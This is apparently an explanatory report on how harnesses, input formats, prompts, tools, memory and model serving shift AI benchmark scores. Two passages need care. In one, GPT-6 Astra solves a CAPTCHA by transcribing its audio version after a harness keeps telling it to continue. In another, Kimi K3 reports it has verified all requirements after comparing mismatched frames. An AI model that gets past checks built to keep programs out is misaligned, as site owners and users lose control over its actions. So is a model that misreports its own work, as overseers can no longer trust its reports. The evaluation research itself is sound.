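The gap on BBQ fell from 16.2 points in Gringras's blog post to 4.9 points in the revision. The blog post reported 83.0% safe answers in multiple choice and 99.2% in open-ended form. In the revision, the multiple-choice figure is 94.3% and the open-ended figure is the same. The gaps for the other four benchmarks did not change.

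### A harness that removed the options

Gringras set out to study harnesses and came across the format effect while looking for the cause of a drop in safety scores. The main experiment tested the same five models plus Gemini 3 Pro on 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks. Three are the benchmarks above, and the fourth tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. Gringras published the hypotheses before collecting the data. The final analysis covers 60,112 answers.

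Each model answered in four set-ups. The first was a single direct call. In the second, a loop called ReAct, the model could reason and use three simple tools before answering. In the third, a copy of the model criticised the model's first answer, which the model could then revise. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the task into sub-questions, a separate call (a "worker") handled each one, and a final call combined the results.

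The direct call produced 75.9% safe answers, ReAct 75.1% and the critic 75.0%. Map-reduce produced 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below the direct call, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Someone reading only these averages would conclude that splitting up a task makes models less safe.

To find the cause, Gringras logged the text of individual calls. Of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 started from a question with lettered options, but option markers appeared in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. On a BBQ item, one worker might be assigned to find the relevant facts in the passage and another to answer the question, and neither prompt would include "cannot be determined" as a permitted answer. The last call did include the original question and its options, but it also had to combine the workers' answers.

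Gringras then built a version of map-reduce that added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and ran it on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
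| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce reduced the number of safe answers by 173, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. The missing options therefore explain much of the apparent harm, though their share ranges from nearly all of it for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The repair also changed the workers' instructions, so some of the recovery may come from the note and not from the options themselves. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause of the harm. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step on a similar set of items without splitting the task, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

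Removing the options raised BBQ scores in the format comparison but seems to have lowered them in map-reduce. With DeepSeek, the share of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ items rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce. In the format comparison, a judge reads the model's free-text answer and can accept "the passage doesn't say" in any wording. In map-reduce, the workers answer fragments of the question in free text, and the last call has to convert those answers back into a letter. That conversion may be what lowers the scores, but Gringras's data can't show whether it is.

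The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average change was close to zero. The wording of the harness's prompts also affected scores. In a follow-up test, stern instructions to check for bias made all six models less accurate on BBQ, because the models started to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer.

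Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without that model, the map-reduce effect falls from 7.3 points to 5.6. The experiments cover only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals. It remains unknown whether tests of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, are equally sensitive to format.

### The same question as text and as an image

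Many models accept images as well as text, so an evaluator can present the same question as text or as an image of that text. The model receives written text as tokens, whereas a vision component first converts an image into tokens of a different kind.

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images of black print on a white background. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 93.6% with text to 30.7% with images, while GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% with text and 96.5% with images. The loss also depended on the task. On a set of school science questions, six of the seven models scored within about three points of their text scores when given images.

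To test whether the weaker models were misreading the images, Sun and colleagues split the task into two steps. In the first, the model only copied out the text in the image. In the second, the researchers gave it that copy as an ordinary text question. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.8% this way, slightly above its result on the original text, so it had been able to read the problems.

Given an image instead of text, most of the models skipped the step-by-step working, and their outputs were between 8.6 and 85 times shorter. The researchers classified more than 5,000 errors and found that images led to more calculation and formatting mistakes but no more conceptual ones. To restore the missing working, they fine-tuned two open models on the models' own worked solutions from text mode, paired with the image versions of the questions. The image scores then matched or exceeded the text scores.

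Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, instead attribute the gap between text and image input mainly to weak perception. They tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, again as text and as images of text. With images, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.6 points, from 81.9% to 80.3%, but GPT-5.2 lost 11.7, and a smaller model, NEO-9B-SFT, lost 31. In preliminary tests on two models, very small type and a handwriting-style font lowered accuracy, and the model with better results on text-recognition benchmarks had the smaller gap.

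*Reading, Not Thinking* provides stronger evidence, at least for the mathematics problems, because the two-step test separates reading from solving, whereas comparing fonts does not. Sun and colleagues also found large effects of font, with differences of up to 38 points and the worst results for handwriting. But when they asked two models to transcribe the handwriting, the models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong, and questions with more transcription errors did not have more wrong answers. An unfamiliar font can evidently hurt performance even when the model can read the words.

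Some of the results in *VISTA-Bench* also fit the reasoning explanation. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on questions about what a picture contains, 9.4 on reasoning questions and 15.7 on questions that combine pictures with specialist knowledge. If misreading were the only cause, scores on the simple questions should have fallen substantially too, unless their text was much easier to read. Misreading probably does matter for models that are poor at reading text in images, and for low-quality images. A single misread minus sign can ruin a calculation while barely changing the average error rate.

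The two-step procedure can also lower a model's score. It cut GPT-5.2's score on the word problems from 96.5% to 68.2%. Some models do better with an image than with text. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of the word problems as text, but 75.9% when it was given the image and told to copy out the text and then solve the problem. An evaluator who had used only the text version would have concluded that Pixtral couldn't do grade-school arithmetic. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when both the question and the instruction were in the image, and 4.5% when the instruction came as text beside it. Such large differences between near-identical tests reflect what triggers step-by-step working more than they reflect mathematical knowledge.

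Most of these images were artificial, and real documents can give the opposite result. Sun and colleagues tested five models on questions about scientific papers, and all five did better with page images from the original PDFs than with text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with text and 77.3% with images. The researchers suggest that developers train these models on many such documents.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in a question with photographs or drawings of what they name, such as a picture of a dog for "dog". Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one replacement and by around 20 with more. Adding blank white images of the same size to the full text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the extra length doesn't explain the drop. Images of the written words caused a much smaller loss than pictures of the objects, so most of the difficulty in this test lay in recognising what the pictures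 showed.

These experiments don't establish the size of any gap for speech, but they suggest how to look for its cause. Some voice systems transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model, so a misheard number or name changes the question. Others process the sound directly. Both kinds have little time to reason in a live conversation, because a pause of even a few seconds feels wrong to the person waiting. An evaluator can separate the effect of mishearing from other causes by giving the same items as text, as speech and as the system's own transcript. Repeating the spoken version without time pressure would then show how much that pressure lowers scores.

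### A person between the model and the answer

In all the tests described so far, the model receives the complete question and the scorer receives the model's answer, but in ordinary use a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects medical advice. Their randomised trial, run from Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine*, had 1,298 participants from the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a person should consider.

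Each participant received up to two scenarios and had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

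The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

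### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show losses at two points. The first was when participants described the scenario to the chatbot. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Llama 3 dropped from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+ from 90.8% to 73.2%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 of them began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

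The larger loss came between the chatbot's suggestions and the participant's final answer. Relevant conditions came up in about two-thirds or more of the conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

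The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another case, a chatbot gave a correct first answer, then added wrong suggestions when the participant supplied more detail. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest other causes.

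The contrast between 95% and 35% somewhat overstates how much accuracy fell when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long lists, and the participants' lists were short. The course of action is a fairer comparison, because both models and participants had to choose one of five options. There the gap was about 12 points or more on average, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. For anyone deciding whether to offer such a chatbot to the public, the most important result is that participants who used these chatbots did no better than the control group. That comparison doesn't depend on the models' solo scores.

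### What a trial with people adds

Benchmark questions present the relevant facts clearly. A trial with human users also tests whether people know which facts to mention, whether the system asks for missing ones, and whether people can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. A trial with a control group also measures how much difference the system makes compared with what people would otherwise do, which a score for the model alone can't measure, however realistic the questions.

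Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, that matched the medical conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, and in several cases they scored above 80% on the benchmark while the participants scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did.

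The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. Its scores for the course of action were only weakly related to those of the human participants, and its scores for the conditions were unrelated to theirs. The simulated patients were copies of one model reading the same instructions, and they varied far less than real users, who differ in what they notice and how they ask. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

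Even experts can fail to make full use of an AI's capabilities. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the assisted doctors.

A serious drawback of trials is the time and expert labour they require. The participants' fees came to only about £2,900, or £2.25 for each of the 1,298 people, but seven doctors prepared the scenarios, and the team ran three pilot studies, obtained ethical approval and replaced 98 participants after a technical fault stopped the chatbots from responding. A developer can rerun a benchmark overnight for every new version of a model, but could not repeat a trial like this one that often.

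The results also describe old models, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. None of the three chatbots used a reasoning model. The researchers call their figures a lower bound on what newer systems might achieve, but add that higher benchmark scores may not lead to better results with real users. Better medical knowledge would do little to help participants who left out a symptom, since these models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when given all the details. A chatbot that asked better questions and ended with one clear recommendation might help much more, and a new trial could test that.

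The participants weren't ill. They read about symptoms in a paragraph that also contained irrelevant details, while a real patient feels the pain, worries about it and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario didn't cover. Real patients might take more care over the conversation, or fear might make them worse at it. The participants also had only one or two attempts at an unfamiliar task and no feedback, so the trial measured only their initial performance. People who use a chatbot every week may learn what information to give it. A trial that followed the same users for several months could measure this, but it would take longer, and the models would be even older when the results came out.

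## Prompts, tools, memory and the control loop

In the Oxford trial, people decided what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. When a model works as an agent, the harness determines both at every step through its prompts, tools, memory and control loop.

### Prompts

Guo and colleagues describe prompting as a way of asking. A better prompt can make a task clearer or set the form of the answer, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On this view, changing a prompt's layout without changing its meaning should make no difference.

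In older models it could make an enormous difference. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the formatting: capital letters in the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of the options, such as "(A)" or "[A]". For each task they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread between the best and the worst,

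$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i),$$

where $\text{acc}(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with format $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, with the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt did not make a comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores across several plausible formats.

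Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, later found much less sensitivity in a newer model. It tested gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. Popular testing programs all word the prompt for this benchmark differently, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks each token, range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This difference was not statistically significant, and repeated tests with a single implementation varied about as much.

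With 198 questions and an accuracy of about 77%, the standard error of a single run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.03,$$

or 3 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. A test of this size would have revealed an effect of 76 points, but it could easily miss one of two or three. The contrast with 2023 is also smaller than it first appears, since a range of 6 points is close to the older median of 7.5. What Epoch AI did not find is any sign of the extreme cases, and it looked for them in one model on one benchmark.

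Those cases would plausibly become rarer with reasoning models, which write a long stretch of working between the prompt and the answer. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by which permitted answer it assigned the highest probability immediately after the prompt, so a stray space could change the result.

Epoch AI still warns that prompts can have large effects in agentic tests, where they also tell the model how to work. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes one such prompt. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave the model an extra message, similar to one it uses in Codex, with instructions to avoid needless test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI did not optimise the message for the benchmark. It published no score without the message, so the message's effect is unknown.

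### Tools

Tools make up for particular weaknesses. A model multiplies two long numbers by predicting the digits of the product, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong, whereas a calculator returns the exact product. Code execution can also do arithmetic, and it lets the model check a million cases, extract figures from a spreadsheet, or test a conjecture before trying to prove it. Search supplies facts that are too recent or obscure for the model to have learned in training.

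Whether to allow a tool depends partly on what the task is for. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new mathematics competitions. It allows code only on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles for programmers, because many of these puzzles are impractical to solve without it. A model can run up to 20 programs per problem.

To measure what tools add, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same questions with and without them. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary named after the benchmark, reports that the model scored 56.8% with reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, page retrieval and code execution. The set-up with tools also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens and allowed 3 million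 tokens in total. The 7.9-point gain therefore comes from the whole set-up, and the two scores aren't enough to work out how much of it is due to search, code or the longer run.

Tools helped far more on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on real PDF documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them under strict marking. An internal harness raised this to 72.7%, and Python tools raised it to 87.6%. The gains probably differed between the two benchmarks because their questions are hard for different reasons. A short program can reliably find and extract figures from a long document, but it can't supply an insight that an expert would need.

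A score with tools can mislead when taken alone. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement lists Humanity's Last Exam results only with tools, 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The gap of almost 8 points may reflect differences in what the two models know, how well they search, or what their search tools return. GPT-6 Astra's score with tools is nearly the same as Mythos Preview's score without them, so a reader who overlooked the label would think the two models were equal.

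An agent with web search may also find the answers to a benchmark, because many benchmark questions and answers are online. Epoch AI describes cases in which an agent can find the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check every transcript for signs that the agent had retrieved an answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions reduce the problem, but a blocklist covers only known sites, and new copies keep appearing. Evaluators also can't disqualify every answer found on the web, because looking up facts is a legitimate use of search in a test of research skill.

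### Memory

An agent's memory is limited to what its harness includes in each model call. When the history of a long task exceeds the context window, the harness has to delete or condense part of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, played badly in the visual games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to how the official harness handled memory. In one of these games, the model might try a few moves and work out in its private reasoning that the blue block is the player and that touching a yellow square restarts the level.

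The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action but kept a record of the moves and the brief accompanying notes. On the next turn, the model could see that it had moved left but not why, and it had to work out the game again.

The harness also used rolling truncation, which deletes the oldest messages when the history exceeds a limit, in this case 175,000 characters. At one character for each of a frame's 64 × 64 cells, about 42 frames reach this limit. The frame in which the yellow square restarted the level would soon be deleted, and the model could walk into a yellow square again.

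OpenAI's own harness changed both settings. With retained reasoning, each new call includes the model's earlier reasoning as well as its moves and their results. With compaction, a summary replaces the old messages when the history grows too long. The summary can include the fact that yellow squares restart the level, even after the frames that showed this are gone.

If the harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves, the model doesn't have to work out the rules again each time. Suppose it needs 3,000 tokens to work out the rules and 300 to choose a move. If the harness deletes the reasoning after each move, 100 moves take 100 × 3,300 = 330,000 tokens. If the harness keeps it, they take 3,000 + 100 × 300 = 33,000. OpenAI reports that the two settings together cut output tokens by a factor of six and raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A similar change raised GPT-6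 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

Losing the reasoning does more than waste tokens because of how OpenAI trains its models. During training, the private reasoning stays in the conversation, and a summary replaces it only when the conversation becomes too long. A model trained this way rarely needs to copy its conclusions into its visible notes, because its earlier reasoning is still there on the next turn. In a harness that deletes the reasoning, only those short notes remain. Models trained to write fuller notes might therefore lose less in the same harness.

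OpenAI's headline figures don't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction. The two harnesses also had limits in different units, with OpenAI's set at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. The company considers this a minor difference because most of the text consists of game grids in which each character is one token.

When compaction summarizes earlier work, the summary may record that a fix failed but omit the reason, and each later summary can lose more. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental alternative to compaction in Codex. The agent keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for details the notes omit, such as a test result.

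### Checking and repairing: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The control loop determines how often the harness calls the model, what it requests each time and when it stops. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, is a good test of these choices because its six problems require complete proofs, which the models of 2025 rarely produced on the first attempt.

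MathArena gave the 2025 problems to several models soon after the contest. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and selected the most promising one, which human markers then graded, with credit for partial progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put the same three models into a loop without any tools and obtained solutions to five of the six problems from each. Their loop works as follows:

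1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour first and forbid guessing.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. In a separate call, the same model acts as a verifier. It checks the proof step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps, where a step may be true but lacks justification.
4. An optional further call removes mistaken objections from the list.
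5. The model revises the proof, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

Requiring five passes helps because a single check is unreliable. Suppose the verifier overlooks a fatal error 30% of the time. If the five checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all of them with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. But if the verifier also wrongly rejects a sound proof 10% of the time, a sound proof passes all five checks only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time, which is one reason to let the model answer objections and try again. The checks are not actually independent, because the same model writes and verifies the proof, so an error it can't recognise may pass every time. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how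 often.

A loop with repair can also turn a draft with one broken step into a complete proof, while a model that only chooses among 32 finished drafts can do no better than the best one.

The comparison overstates what the checking itself contributes. Huang and Yang ran their loop as many times as it took to get a solution, while MathArena stopped at 32 drafts. The loop also let the model reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft, so step 2 would have helped even without a verifier. MathArena used two independent markers, while Huang and Yang offered the published proofs as their evidence. They give their result as about 85.7%, which would correspond to 36 of the contest's 42 points, although five out of six is 83.3%. In their first experiments they also gave Gemini hints for two problems, such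 as "use induction". They later solved both without hints, but with more computation.

MathArena itself ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a second contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released the code. The model scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% alone. The gain is therefore real and extends beyond the problems on which Huang and Yang developed their claim, though this result still doesn't separate the effect of better checking from that of more computation.

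Even with the loop, all three models failed the sixth Olympiad problem, where Gemini's attempt relied on a false assumption about how tiles can lie on a grid. Repeated checking helps when the model can produce most of a proof and recognise its flaws, but much less when it never finds the central idea.

Such a loop adds little to newer models at this level. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 US Olympiad. On research-level problems, developers still use other models to check a model's work and keep it trying. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a system that lets a ChatGPT model consult a "council" of other models when it gets stuck. The system had the best score in that test, with six or seven problems out of ten, but the magazine notes this kind of help is expensive.

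### Whether the model hears about its mistakes

In the Olympiad loop, the harness starts every check. Most agent harnesses leave far more to the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, an October 2026 study from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, examined what happens after something goes wrong. They ran five models in several harnesses on three sets of tasks, among them the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4. Apart from a few adjustments, the harnesses kept their own defaults, which differ widely:

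| Harness | Tools | When the context fills up | Limit on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Terminal, file editor and three others | No condensing, but a window of 1 million tokens | 500 steps, and a detector for repeated failures |
| DeepSeek Harness | 26 standard tools | Compacts at 80% of the window | None |
| PI | Read, edit, write and run commands | Compacts near the end of the window | None |
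| openJiuwen | Seven coding tools | Compresses the history | Eight outer rounds |
| Codex | Code execution | Compacts, with a window of 272,000 tokens | None |
| Claude Code | 21 tools | Compacts, with a window of 1 million tokens | None |

(The limits in the last column belong to the harness. Each benchmark also sets a time limit.)

Li and colleagues selected ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs in which the same model attempted the same task, once in the OpenHands harness and once in PI. They found 192 points at which the agent received a sign of failure, such as an error message, and classified the response to each. The model started 180 of the responses itself, and the harness prompted or performed the other 12. In 133 cases the agent diagnosed the problem or made a targeted repair, and this worked 116 times. It changed strategy in 16 cases, and this resolved the problem every time. It simply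 repeated itself 11 times, seven of them in a single run.

The models in these runs were evidently good at repairing mistakes they were told about. However, the count can't include failures that produced no signal, and Li and colleagues conclude that this lack of a signal often accounted for the difference between harnesses. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness returned the failure in a form the model could use.

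The clearest example is a small image-editing task in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move text to the left of a picture. In both PI and openJiuwen, the model sent a script to the image editor GIMP but left out the command to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. PI has no time limit on a command unless the model sets one, and Kimi K3 had not. The command never returned, so the model received no response, and the PI run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file.

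In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out that its script never told GIMP to quit, found that GIMP had already written the picture, checked it and finished in 11 minutes. The pass was partly luck, because the command had saved its output before the shell stopped it. Even so, a table of results would show a pass and a fail for the same model with the same bug, and the failed run gives no evidence about whether Kimi can recover.

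On two of the benchmarks, 34 PI runs ended this way, with a command that never returned. But the missing time limit does much less harm to a model that sets its own, so the effect of a harness feature depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra set a limit on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI, and it scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4 in PI than in any other harness.

A second kind of failure came from edits in the wrong format. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times, which avoids wasting money on an endless loop. It stopped 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi repeatedly requested an edit without including the text to insert. In one task, repairing a payments system, Kimi finished designing the solution but then sent the same incomplete edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code.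 The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

Responsibility for these failures is harder to assign than for the hung command. Kimi made the mistake repeatedly, which shows a real weakness in using one editing tool, but the results count the zero as a failure to repair a payments system. Kimi avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing a new file and editing an existing one. Li and colleagues recommend that a harness explain exactly what is missing from a request and give a warning before ending the run.

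Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model reaches the maximum length for one output. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. This let openJiuwen resume 100 runs, 48 of which went on to score above zero.

A request to continue can also lead an agent to attempt something it had first left to the user. On one shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. Two of them ended the run with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent an automatic message to continue with the task. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle, passed the check and received full marks. The higher score does show a capability, but many companies would prefer an agent that stops and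 asks the user.

These transcripts are better evidence of why individual runs failed than of how common each cause is. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so a pair of runs may differ partly by chance, and ten pairs are a small sample. The counts of 34 hung runs and 55 stopped runs are more reliable because they come from all the final attempts on the relevant benchmarks.

### Knowing when the work is done

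An agent must also recognise when to stop, but it often lacks feedback on this, whichever harness it runs in. Li and colleagues read all 45 Terminal-Bench 4 runs that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. Thirty-five ended with a final report, and in every report the agent stated that it had verified all the requirements. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and explained it away, and the grader later failed the work on that point.

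Lost memory does not explain the result. Only one of the 63 tasks grew long enough for openJiuwen to compress the history. It reduced 1,450 messages to three, from about 834,000 tokens to 7,800, but kept the measurements, the rejected ideas and the point at which to resume. That run failed two tests, and Kimi's run on the same task in PI failed the same two.

The agent failed because it checked its work against the wrong thing. One task was to design a chip for a simple game console whose video output had to match a reference image exactly. The agent did not have the reference, so it built its own simulation of the console to compare against. It fixed some real faults, but a small mismatch remained. Instead of finding the cause, the agent compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its simulation, found no difference and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels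 out of 61,440. In DeepSeek Harness, the same model fixed the remaining fault and passed.

Before an agent finishes, openJiuwen prompts it to recheck every requirement. This prompt appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it did not decide the result in any of the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared. On the console task, the agent repeated the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. Self-checking worked much better in the Olympiad loop, probably because a proof contains most of what a verifier needs to judge it. On the console task, the agent could not see the correct picture, so rechecking did not help.

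A run can also end normally with very little done. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the same family, on ClawMark. This benchmark covers office work that spans several simulated days and includes images. They made 400 attempts in each of four harnesses and recorded how many ended normally with a result the scorer could read, correct or not.

| Harness | Mean score out of 100 | Attempts that ended normally | Attempts with a missing action |
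|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88.0% | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53.3% | 0% |
| Codex | 12.0 | 100.0% | 6.8% |
| Pi | 11.9 | 99.3% | 40.5% |

The two harnesses in which almost every run ended normally had by far the lowest scores. An evaluator who checked only for crashes and timeouts would have found nothing wrong with them and might have concluded that Kimi K2.7 was bad at office work. By contrast, almost half of DeepAgents' runs ended abnormally, yet those runs contributed nearly a third of its score because ClawMark gives credit for partial progress.

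Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause in the transcripts. In some runs, the model's reasoning included a planned action, but the output that followed contained neither a tool request nor any visible text, so the action never happened. The last column of the table gives the share of attempts with at least one such missing action. Missing actions occurred only in the two low-scoring harnesses, so they appear to explain the low scores.

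Missing actions can explain very little of the difference. Within Codex and within Pi, attempts with a missing action scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without one. In Codex, more than 93% of attempts had no missing action, yet the average score was only 12. Both harnesses could work with ClawMark, since the other two models tested on it scored above 50 in each. Kimi's ClawMark runs in these harnesses used few tokens, which suggests that they stopped early, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish why. The low scores came from something about the combination of Kimi, these two harnesses and ClawMark, but it could not be identified from the scores or the rate of normal endings.

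## Serving, machine resources and budgets

An evaluator can run the same tasks twice with the same model and harness and get different scores. The score also depends on the company computers that run the model, the separate machine that runs the agent's commands, and the evaluator's budget.

### The same weights from different providers

Serving a model means loading its weights onto computers and answering requests through an API. Any company can serve an open-weight model, so an evaluator can often choose among a dozen or more providers that all offer a model with the same name.

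Epoch AI tested whether the choice of provider affects scores by running five open models, including gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, and providers handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators therefore get the least reliable service just after a release, when people most want a score.

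Most of the causes were mundane. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, which cap how many a customer may send in a given time. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer these questions properly, and several providers didn't allow that. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning setting was lost in transmission, so gpt-oss scored the same at low, medium and high. An evaluator who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

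Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. For the scores it publishes, however, it almost always reruns questions until the errors are gone, so the part of these gaps caused by rate limits would largely disappear in a careful evaluation. A lost setting is more dangerous because it produces no error message. The answer looks normal, so its faults are attributed to the model.

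Providers may also quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run but rounds its weights. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B. The six that used 8-bit versions scored on average 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit services on a set of competition mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a harder contest. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is a difference of fewer than three problems. The paper also gives two different figures for the largest AIME gap between any two services, 9.5 and 12.5 points.

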